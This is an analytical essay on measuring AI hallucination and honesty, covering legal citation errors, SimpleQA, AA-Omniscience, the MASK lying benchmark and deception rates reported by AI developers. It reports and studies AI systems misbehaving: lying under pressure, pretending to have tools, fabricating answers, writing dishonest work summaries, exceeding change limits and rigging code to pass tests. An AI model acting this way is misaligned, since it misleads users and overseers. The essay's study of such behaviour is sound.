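Suppose the patient who took 50 mg of tarvolin sues, and a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft the brief. The brief argues that the time limit for suing starts when a patient discovers the cause of an injury, and cites an imaginary case called *Marsh v. Orley*. The legal rule is correct in every row of this table except the one about the overruled case.

| Error | Claim-level metric | Stanford definition | Court |
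|---|---|---|---|
| *Marsh v. Orley* does not exist | one false claim, or none if the grader checks only the rule | hallucinated | sanctions likely |
| The case is real, but the quotation from it is invented | one false claim, or none if the grader checks only the meaning | hallucinated | sanctions likely |
| The case is real but does not support the rule | one false claim, or none if the grader checks only the rule | hallucinated | sanctions possible, but lawyers may argue for a generous reading |
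| A later court overruled the case | one false claim, if the grader's sources are up to date | hallucinated | a correction or sanctions, depending partly on what the lawyer knew |
| The page number is wrong | one false claim, or none if the grader ignores page numbers | hallucinated, read literally | usually a correction at most |

The last column is an estimate because judges have wide discretion, but it distinguishes errors that the other two columns don't. A claim-level metric counts an invented case and a wrong page number equally, or misses both. The Stanford definition covers the invented case but doesn't rank it above the wrong page number. Magesh and colleagues count an overruled case as misgrounded, although they acknowledge that it might still help a lawyer begin research.

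The test in *TSC v. Northway* would also separate most of these errors if it applied to judges. A reasonable judge would care whether an earlier court had adopted the rule, even if the rule was correct, but would hardly care that the passage was on page 221 instead of 212.

A citation can also mislead even when it is real, current and on topic. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot says yes and cites a rule that gives 30 days, but another part of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asks on day 10 will only hurry unnecessarily, but someone who asks on day 40 may give up an appeal they could still file. Taranukhin and Shwartz illustrated their method by grading 18 answers they had written themselves, so their paper doesn't show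 how often real systems make such errors.

### What courts have punished

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database had 1,352 cases in April 2026. By October it had 2,203, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to Demir. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

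The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. It also depends on what courts notice. A quick search can show that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the point. The 42% therefore probably understates how common misuse of real cases is among AI errors in court filings.

These cases also suggest why courts punish false citations. A false citation that had no effect on the case would be punished if sanctions depended on the failure to check it, but not if they depended on its effect.

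The early case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) supports the second explanation. A passenger's lawyers submitted a filing with cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge sanctioned them under Rule 11. The invented cases did not change the outcome, because the judge dismissed the passenger's claim as too late. The sanction punished dishonesty as well as carelessness, since the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because of misleading statements they made after the other side couldn't find the cases.

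*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) lists another decision that fits this pattern. The court sanctioned a lawyer for citing authorities that AI had made up, but refused to make the lawyer pay the opponents because the opponents had not alerted the court to the fabrications. The sanction therefore had a purpose other than compensating the other side.

New rules also focus on checking. Demir describes proposals in California and Texas. The State Bar of California's would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and the Texas one would require people who sign filings to vouch that their citations, quotations and accounts of rulings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a new state court rule that requires similar verification. As described, none of these requirements depends on whether a false citation affected the result.

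This evidence favours the duty to check, but it comes from only a few decisions and rules. The effect on a case can still matter, since trivial false testimony can lead to a lighter sanction. A better test would compare the size of sanctions in cases where the false citation mattered to the argument with those where it didn't, while accounting for whether the lawyer admitted the mistake. Researchers could start from Charlotin's database, which is available as a spreadsheet (Vaquill, 2026), but they would have to read the decisions to judge how much each citation mattered.

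### The contrast with medicine

Courts may treat an error as grave even when it is caught in time. A lawyer who cites an invented case may be fined or referred to the bar even if the judge discovers the invention before relying on it. NCC MERP's index of medication errors, by contrast, grades an error as less severe if it is caught in time, so a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects before the patient takes it falls into one of the lowest categories.

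Courts treat a fabricated case as more serious than a wrong page number partly because judges rely on lawyers' word. They don't have time to check that every cited case exists, and one fabricated case gives them reason to doubt the rest of the brief. A wrong page number does far less damage to that trust, because careful people also make such mistakes.

Another explanation is based on harm. Demir points out that someone has to check the citations and that courts must then hold hearings and decide on sanctions, so an invented case can waste time and money even if it doesn't affect the result. Counting that waste as harm weakens the contrast with medicine, but it doesn't explain why judges also care whether a lawyer was honest about the mistake afterwards.

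NCC MERP designed its index to help hospitals track errors, while sanctions punish the lawyer who signed the filing, even when a chatbot invented the case. A developer can't use sanctions as a ready-made scale for grading a model's answers, but they show that an error can be serious because of the assurance that came with it, even when its direct consequences are small.

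## Why fewer errors need not mean more honesty

Whether a false statement is dishonest depends on whether the model believed it, and a factual error rate doesn't measure that. The rate falls when a model learns more facts, stops bluffing or stops answering hard questions, and only some of these changes make it more honest.

### Four answers about tarvolin

In this table, the chatbot says something false or misleading about tarvolin for four different reasons.

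| Case | What lies behind the answer | What the chatbot writes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | It learned the dose from a misprinted leaflet. | "The usual dose is 50 mg." | one major |
| Guess stated as fact | It has no information about the dose and picks a number. | "The usual dose is 50 mg." | one major |
| Contradiction | Its reasoning gives the dose as 5 mg, but a seller has told it to sell more tablets. | "The usual dose is 50 mg." | one major |
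| Misleading truth | In the trial, blood pressure fell in 70% of patients on tarvolin and in 70% of those on a dummy pill. | "In the trial, blood pressure fell in 70% of patients on tarvolin." | none |

Of the four cases, only the mistake is honest, but the guess and the contradiction produce the same sentence, and a patient who acted on it would take the same overdose in all three cases. A severity weight depends on the claim and its likely consequences, so no choice of weight can distinguish these three. The misleading truth is accurate, so it adds nothing to the error rate at any weight. A count of omissions would include it only if somebody had listed the result for the dummy pill as something the answer should mention.

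A fall in the error rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It knows 60 of the answers and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right. Its developer then trains two new versions, one that knows more answers and one that guesses less often when it doesn't know the answer.

| Version | Answers it knows | Guesses | Admits it doesn't know | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
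| Original | 60 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Knows more | 80 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Bluffs less | 60 | 20 | 20 | 15 |

Both new versions halve the error rate and guess only 20 times, half as often as the original. But the version that gives more correct answers still guesses whenever it lacks the answer, so on harder questions it would guess as often as the original did. A developer has to report abstentions to distinguish the two versions.

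### Saying "I don't know"

The GPT-5 card makes this possible for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI published the shares of right and wrong answers without web search, and the remainder should be abstentions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
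| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |

By accuracy alone, gpt-5-thinking-mini is slightly worse than o4-mini, the model it replaced. It also gives about a third as many wrong answers. A score that penalises wrong answers can take both facts into account:

score = right − λ × wrong

Here λ (lambda) is the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the good done by a right one. The two models tie when 22 − 26λ = 24 − 75λ, which gives λ ≈ 0.04. If a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right one does good, gpt-5-thinking-mini is better. Because the published shares are rounded, the tie could fall anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

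The abstentions also look mostly honest. A model that declined to answer at random would give fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini's wrong-answer rate was 49 percentage points lower, while its right-answer rate was only 2 points lower.

A model can abstain often, though, and still be bad at identifying the questions it will get wrong. The smallest model in the table, gpt-5-thinking-nano, declined to answer most often, yet 74% of the answers it gave were wrong.

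The size of the improvement also depends on the denominator of the hallucination rate. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the total for one of its two hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the questions a model did not answer correctly. Moving from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini cuts the hallucination rate from 75% to 26% by OpenAI's definition, from 76% to 54% with abstentions left out, and from 99% to 33% by Artificial Analysis' definition.

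### Why models guess

The OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, opens with an example of a guess stated as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each date alone could have been an honest mistake, but together they show that the model was guessing.

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, models learn to imitate a large collection of text. A fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday, is hard to learn from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

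Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can raise the score but can't lower it, so a model that always guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

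Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match:

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Answering raises its expected score only when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 for 90%. A target of zero gives ordinary grading, with no penalty.

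Under this formula, the λ of 0.04 from the SimpleQA result corresponds to a confidence target of about 4%. Someone would prefer o4-mini only if they wanted an answer even when it was at least 96% likely to be wrong.

The scheme rewards honesty about confidence without requiring access to a model's beliefs. However, it works only over many questions, because a single wrong answer can't show whether a chatbot was honest. A chatbot that is 95% sure of a wrong dose because of a misprinted leaflet should answer at a target of 90%, and it loses nine points despite being honest. If it is right on 95% of such questions, it still averages half a point per question.

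One objection is that users rarely state a confidence target. A model could learn to respect targets in tests and keep bluffing when no target is given. A high score on tests with targets would not rule this out, but testing the model both with and without a target would reveal it.

The penalty is also the same for every wrong answer at a given target, so a wrong year for tarvolin is penalized as much as a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for the size of errors. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. An explicit target, even an arbitrary one, at least lets every developer train for the same rule.

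### The most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis built a test around this argument. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 short questions about business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, without web search. Their main score is:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

This amounts to a λ of 1, or a confidence target of 50%. But the prompt reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) doesn't give the models this target. It states only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A model that responded by answering only when it was at least 90% sure would score lower than one that answered whenever it was at least 51% sure.

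The test accounts for severity in one small way. If the right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly right and neither gains nor loses a point. All other wrong answers lose the same number of points, however far off they are.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Scores have since risen a lot. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, dropped questions most models had mastered. It puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

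Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, answering 68% of questions correctly, but its index implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's index and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 would lead Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate is easy to misread:

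hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

When Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this didn't mean 91% of its answers were false. Results for three Claude models tested on the original questions show how much the rate can differ from the number of errors. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the accuracies and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported.

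| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

All three models gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions. Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate because it left 84% of the questions without a correct answer and declined most of those. Fable 5.1 left only 33% without a correct answer, so a similar number of wrong answers makes up a much larger share of those questions.

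The hallucination rate is meant to show how readily a model bluffs when it doesn't know the answer, so it is a closer measure of honesty than a plain error rate. But it also counts honest mistakes. Suppose a model knows 98 of 100 answers, has learned false answers to the other two from misprints, and never guesses. Its hallucination rate is 100%. As a model learns more, honest mistakes may make up a larger share of its remaining errors, although nobody has measured that share.

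A model can also get a low hallucination rate by knowing little and declining often. In a September 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a very small model that presumably declines to answer nearly every question. In the October revision, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. It can't have answered more than about 48% of questions correctly, or its index would have put it in the top three.

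The index can improve while the hallucination rate gets worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 gained 7 index points over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. If Opus 4.8 answered about half the questions correctly, these figures imply that the share of right answers rose by roughly 9 points and the share of wrong answers by roughly 2.

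The measures agree for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. At any plausible accuracy, wrong answers therefore fell by about half. More knowledge explains only a small part of this drop, so Astra must have declined many more of the questions it couldn't answer. This increase is better evidence of a gain in honesty than a lower error rate alone.

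Kalai and colleagues argued that special hallucination tests would achieve little as long as the main leaderboards rewarded guessing. The leaderboards' incentives have since partly changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in its general ranking, so a model can lose places there by guessing.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

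Checking whether a model contradicts what it believes requires a different test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns one checkable statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no statements they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. They also give the model a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. A grader model identifies what each answer asserts. The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief.

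The method separates an honest mistake from a contradiction. A chatbot that gives the dose of tarvolin as 50 mg, both when asked neutrally and when working for the seller, is inaccurate but honest. If it says 5 mg when asked neutrally and 50 mg when working for the seller, it has lied.

MASK does not detect guessing. If the chatbot answers 5, 20 and 50 mg when asked neutrally about the dose, MASK records that the chatbot has no belief, and nothing it then says about the dose counts as a lie. AA-Omniscience does penalise a wrong guess, but it can't distinguish one from an honest mistake.

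Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. These are the shares of examples on which some of them lied:

| Model | Lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but were not more honest (correlation −0.60). This is the most direct evidence that accuracy can improve without honesty improving. Ren and colleagues accuse developers of confusing the two, citing how Anthropic previously defined honesty tests as tests of whether a model gives accurate information.

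The negative correlation may overstate how much honesty declines with model size. A model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Small models may therefore look more honest partly because they have fewer beliefs to contradict. The finding that greater size doesn't make models more honest is safer than the suggestion that it makes them less honest.

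The pressure on the model also complicates the result. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of situation in MASK. In one, the model privately receives facts and encouragement to give the user a false account. In another, the user asks for disinformation. Following instructions does not excuse the model if the reader will believe the text. For this reason, Ren and colleagues chose realistic situations and left out obvious games. They did not check separately whether the model meant to deceive.

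When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched the test's verdict 84% of the time, which gives the test some support. In a sample of 150 examples, verdicts based on human labels agreed with the automatic ones 86% of the time. With that much disagreement, small gaps between models, like the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, mean little.

MASK also doesn't account for severity or omissions. A lie about a poverty rate counts as much as a lie about a dose, and a true but misleading statement counts as honest. Evasive answers also count as honest, so a developer could improve a model's score by training it to dodge awkward questions. The published breakdown would make this visible because it lists evasions separately. No model in that breakdown was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

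### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic now uses MASK itself. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic lists it under "Honesty and hallucinations" with tests of factual knowledge, factual knowledge in several languages, false premises and missing inputs. These are some of the results as *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives them, with higher scores better:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
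|---|---|---|---|
| Honest under pressure (MASK) | 95.4% | 90.3% | 95.4% |
| Rejects a false premise | 56.7% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Doesn't pretend to have a missing tool | 61.8% | 26.0% | 84.8% |

Haiku 4.5 and Mythos Preview tie on MASK, so answering far more factual questions correctly made no difference to the kind of honesty MASK measures. Mythos Preview got about 70% of questions right on both knowledge tests, while Haiku 4.5 got only 6.5% right on one of them.

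Models also rank differently across the honesty tests. Haiku 4.5 ties for the best score under pressure but has the worst score on false premises. Opus 4.6 rarely lied under pressure, but when a prompt called for a tool it didn't have, it acted as if it had the tool 74% of the time. Earlier Claude models often made up results, as if a database had replied. A developer could make almost any of its models look honest by publishing results from only one of these tests.

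Even for a single model, how often it admits ignorance when it lacks the right answer varies between question sets. On a set of hard questions written by people at Anthropic or for it, Mythos Preview was right on 60.1%, unsure on 12.9% and wrong on 27%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 68% of the time instead of saying it was unsure. On the multilingual questions, it was wrong on 12.1% and unsure on 55.2%, so that rate was only 18%.

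Anthropic's definition of honesty also rules out using true statements to create false impressions through framing or omission. None of the five tests targets this. Anthropic looks for important omissions in a separate, broader audit of behaviour.

A later result concerns summaries of coding work, where a dishonest summary can hide a failure from the person relying on the code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. A factual error rate for ordinary questions would not have shown the problem or the improvement.

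### Deception rates at OpenAI

OpenAI tests for deception by giving a model a task it can't complete and checking whether it admits this. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported large gains over o3, at least for some tasks. The last two rows of this table are calculated from OpenAI's figures for abstention and wrong answers.

| Failure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about an image that isn't there | 87% | 9% | 90% |
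| Hides that its browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Deceives about an impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Doesn't abstain when a question is unanswerable | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Gives a wrong answer on SimpleQA | 46% | 40% | 13% |

The largest gains came where OpenAI had trained for them, by putting gpt-5-thinking in situations with missing images and disabled tools and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. That training carried over only weakly to gaps in knowledge. When gpt-5-thinking didn't get a SimpleQA question right, it gave a wrong answer about 89% of the time rather than declining to answer. Some of those wrong answers were honest mistakes, but probably far from all of them.

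Four months later the gains proved fragile. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reported these deception rates:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
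| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In the same card, OpenAI described GPT-5.2's factual errors as on par with its predecessors' or slightly rarer. That comparison did not show how the model's honesty had changed. The model invented answers about missing images far more often than before, but its deception in ordinary use fell by 79% in relative terms, so the missing-image test alone would also have been misleading.

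OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts with strict output rules. An instruction such as "Only output an integer" doesn't allow a model to say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 followed the instruction instead of reporting the problem. The table only partly supports this explanation, because GPT-5.2 was 55 points worse than GPT-5.1 under strict rules and still 20 points worse under lenient ones. Strict rules are also no excuse from the user's point of view, because software that receives an invented integer cannot distinguish it from a valid answer.

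In some of the coding tasks behind the rise, the request didn't match the code the model was working on, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign", since the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. If it is benign, a severity threshold that excluded such cases would have produced a smaller rise, or perhaps none.

The rate for ordinary traffic also mixes mild failures with serious ones. It covers invented facts and citations, lies about what a tool returned, and final answers that are more confident than the model's reasoning. An overconfident date for tarvolin's approval and an invented study of its safety would each count once. The fall from 7.7% to 1.6% therefore shows that deception became rarer overall, but not whether the most serious deception became rarer.

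### Worse overall, no worse at the serious end

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 show that error rates and measures of misbehaviour can move in opposite directions. OpenAI reported that the model's claims were false less often than GPT-5.4's in conversations users had flagged, but its test for deception found more cases of fabricated facts than with GPT-5.4 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, which may have affected the two models differently. Until OpenAI resolves this question, neither result alone is a good measure of the model's honesty.

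GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulated coding work, but the severity grades show that nearly all of the added misbehaviour was mild and that serious misbehaviour was no worse.

Only some of the added misbehaviour concerns honesty. GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own, which can mislead a user about who did what. It also more often ignored limits on which changes it could make, or started work when the user had only asked a question. These last two are failures of restraint, which a model can commit while reporting truthfully on everything it did.

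A finding of "no worse" is also weaker than it sounds, because only about one in 10,000 samples was a serious case. At that rate, a developer would need about 235,000 samples per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled.

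## Which error weights an honesty measure needs

Severity weights depend on how much a false statement might harm a reader. A developer could instead weight the statement by how confidently the model made it, what evidence the model had against it, how hard the error would be for a reader to notice, or whether it hid the model's own failure. The same models can rank differently depending on which weights the developer chooses, and some of these weights have little to do with honesty.

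*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed truthfulness standards that outside bodies could enforce. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describe how each company wants its models to behave. Neither company's document gives errors numerical weights, but both treat some faults as worse than others.

### Expected harm

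An evaluator can weight each false statement by its expected harm, as in medicine. A wrong dose of the drug tarvolin would then count for a lot and a wrong year for almost nothing, which is what a patient would want.

For risky requests, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. A grader usually doesn't know who the reader is, but could rate errors the same way. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the dose of tarvolin and the chatbot tells them 50 mg. Perhaps 900 follow the dose on the box instead, 90 take 50 mg and feel dizzy, and 10 end up in hospital. These numbers are guesses, but once a developer publishes them, other people can dispute them.

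Harm is the wrong basis for judging honesty. Kant argued that if we derive a duty of truthfulness from the harm lies do to others, we have really proved a duty of benevolence. Suppose a chatbot honestly repeats a dangerous dose from a misprinted leaflet. If errors were weighted by harm, that error would get the heaviest weight, and a lie that was unlikely to hurt anyone would barely count.

Evans and colleagues give a practical reason not to start with a standard based on the damage a statement causes. Someone would have to trace what happened after each statement, and would miss people who never realised they had been deceived. Weighting errors by potential harm avoids this tracing, but it requires severity ratings from experts and data on how often readers act on such claims without checking them.

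### Stated confidence

An honesty measure could give a false claim more weight the more confidently the model states it. OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. The argument for weighting by confidence is that confidence is part of the information an answer gives the reader, so overstating it misleads people even when the claim is true.

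If only false claims carry a penalty, though, a model can lower its penalty by hedging everything. The Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts, prevents this by also penalising doubt about true claims. If c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1:

penalty = c² if the claim is false, or (1 − c)² if it is true

If a model gives a claim a probability p of being true and states a confidence of c, its expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is lowest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual confidence. The score also reproduces OpenAI's order for yes-or-no claims. If a confident answer means 95%, a hedged one 70% and no answer 50%, the penalties are 0.00 for a confident right answer, 0.09 for a hedged right answer, 0.25 for no answer, 0.49 for a hedged wrong answer and 0.90 for a confident wrong answer.

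Chatbots rarely state their confidence as a number. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" instead. One reader may take "I think it's 50 mg" to mean 90% confidence, and another may take it to mean 60%. OpenAI also wants more explicit hedging where a wrong answer could do more harm, so the same phrase may express a different amount of doubt in an answer about a medicine than in one about a film. An evaluator would need to survey readers on what they take these phrases to mean.

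The evaluator would also need many claims, both true and false, because the Brier score penalises a single honest mistake as heavily as a bluff.

### Evidence against the claim

This basis gives a false statement more weight if the information available to the model suggested it was false. A strict version counts the statement only if the model had evidence that it was false, as when the dose is 5 mg in its reasoning but 50 mg in its answer. The MASK benchmark is close to this version.

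Evans and colleagues propose a broader test. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system should have been able to recognise this. Stating a dose picked at random would be negligent, even if the model had no evidence against that particular number.

Weighting errors by evidence comes closer than the other bases to separating mistakes from lies. A chatbot that had good reason to trust the misprinted leaflet would be neither lying nor negligent. The broader version also doesn't require deciding whether a model has beliefs.

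But negligence isn't dishonesty, as Evans and colleagues recognise. They would judge a statement by what other current AI systems could have recognised, so that a company couldn't escape blame by deploying a weak model. In their example, a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type. The claim is negligent if nearly all similar systems would have given a more truthful answer. A small model that sincerely states the wrong dose of tarvolin could therefore be negligent but honest.

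The strict version has a different weakness. Suppose the tarvolin seller trains a chatbot by rewarding it both for recommending 50 mg and for never contradicting its own beliefs. The chatbot might then learn to believe that 50 mg is correct, which would satisfy the strict version. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion".

To apply either version, an evaluator needs a record of what was in the model's context, including search results, documents and tool outputs. The broader version also requires answers from comparable models. The model's written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's reasoning to do this, but they acknowledge that training may not always work as they intend.

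### Difficulty of detection

An evaluator could also weight each error by the share of readers who would miss it. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational AI could lie only to the people who know least about a subject, so that those able to expose the lie would never see it. A test whose questions all sound as if an expert wrote them would not detect this behaviour.

How hard an error is to notice depends on the subject and the reader, and is weak evidence of the model's honesty. An honest mistake about how two medicines interact may be much harder to spot than a crude lie. Expected harm already includes the chance that the reader notices the error, so multiplying harm by difficulty of detection would count detection twice, unless the harm rating assumed that the reader believed the claim.

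Comparing the answers that different readers get would be more useful. If the chatbot tells pharmacists 5 mg and patients 50 mg, the gap is more suspicious than either answer alone. To set the weight itself, an evaluator would need an experiment in which people with varying knowledge look for planted errors. Some of them should be able to ask the chatbot follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the reader's mind, a question Evans and colleagues suggest for uncovering misleading answers.

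### Hidden failures

The fifth basis gives extra weight to false statements that make the model's work look better than it was. Suppose a patient asks the chatbot to check a dose against a leaflet, and the chatbot reports that the dose matches even though the file didn't open.

Both companies' documents forbid this. OpenAI wants its models to be forthright about their actions and capabilities, especially when a reasonable user might find the information surprising or consequential. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to deliberately give a worse answer while implying it is the best it can do. If Claude can't find a real fix for failing code, they want it to tell the user instead of rigging the code to pass the tests.

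The best argument for this basis is that the evidence is unusually good. Logs record whether the file opened, so nobody has to estimate harm or work out what the model believed. The direction of the errors is also informative. Suppose 100 tasks succeed, 100 fail, and a model misreports 20 of the 200 outcomes. If the model were just careless, it should report successes as failures about as often as the reverse. At least 19 of the 20 errors would then be failures reported as successes only about one time in 50,000.

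Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth, and such a pattern would fit that definition. It would not prove an intention to deceive, because a model might sincerely overrate its work. Evans and colleagues note that people have self-serving biases too.

This basis is also too narrow to use alone, because a chatbot can be dishonest without protecting its own record. It might recommend 50 mg to help the seller, or assure a user that his girlfriend will forgive him for cheating, which is OpenAI's example of a forbidden white lie. To apply this basis, an evaluator needs complete logs and tasks with known outcomes, which are easier to get for coding than for conversation.

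### Two invented models

Suppose two models each handle 100 requests about medicines. Model A guesses a medicine's approval year 30 times, states each guess as fact, and is always wrong. Model B makes four false statements, each time saying it checked a dose against a leaflet when the file did not open.

A wrong year does no harm. One in ten of the unchecked doses is wrong, and a wrong dose does 20 points of harm, so each of B's false assurances has an expected harm of 2 points. Both models sound 90% sure, so each error gets a penalty of 0.81. Only 5% of readers who look up a year miss the mistake, but no reader can see whether a file opened.

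| Basis for the weight | Each error by A | Each error by B | Total for A | Total for B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equal | 1 | 1 | 30 | 4 | B |
| Expected harm | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | A |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.81 | 24.3 | 3.2 | B |
| Evidence: knew it was false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | A |
| Evidence: should have known it was unreliable | 1 | 1 | 30 | 4 | B |
| Detection: missed by readers who check | 0.05 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | A |
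| Hides a failure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | A |

B is better if all errors count equally or are weighted by confidence. A is better if they are weighted by harm, detection or hidden failures. If they are weighted by evidence, the ranking depends on whether bluffing counts as a fault.

Weighting errors by detection can reverse the ranking in the same way. If 90% of readers never look up a year, about 90% will miss each of A's errors. A's total then rises to about 27, and B comes out ahead. Two developers could therefore agree on a basis for the weights and still disagree about which model is better.

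Neither model is honest. A presents guesses as knowledge, and those guesses have no weight in three of the rows that favour A. B would still be the worse choice for most patients, because they can't tell which of its assurances are false.

### The dispute over small lies

In the 1797 essay quoted in Wikipedia's *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Kant wrote that the definition of a lie "does not require the additional condition that it must do harm to another". OpenAI forbids its models to tell white lies by default, and Askell and Carlsmith want honesty to work almost like an absolute rule for Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, follows a similar code but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely.

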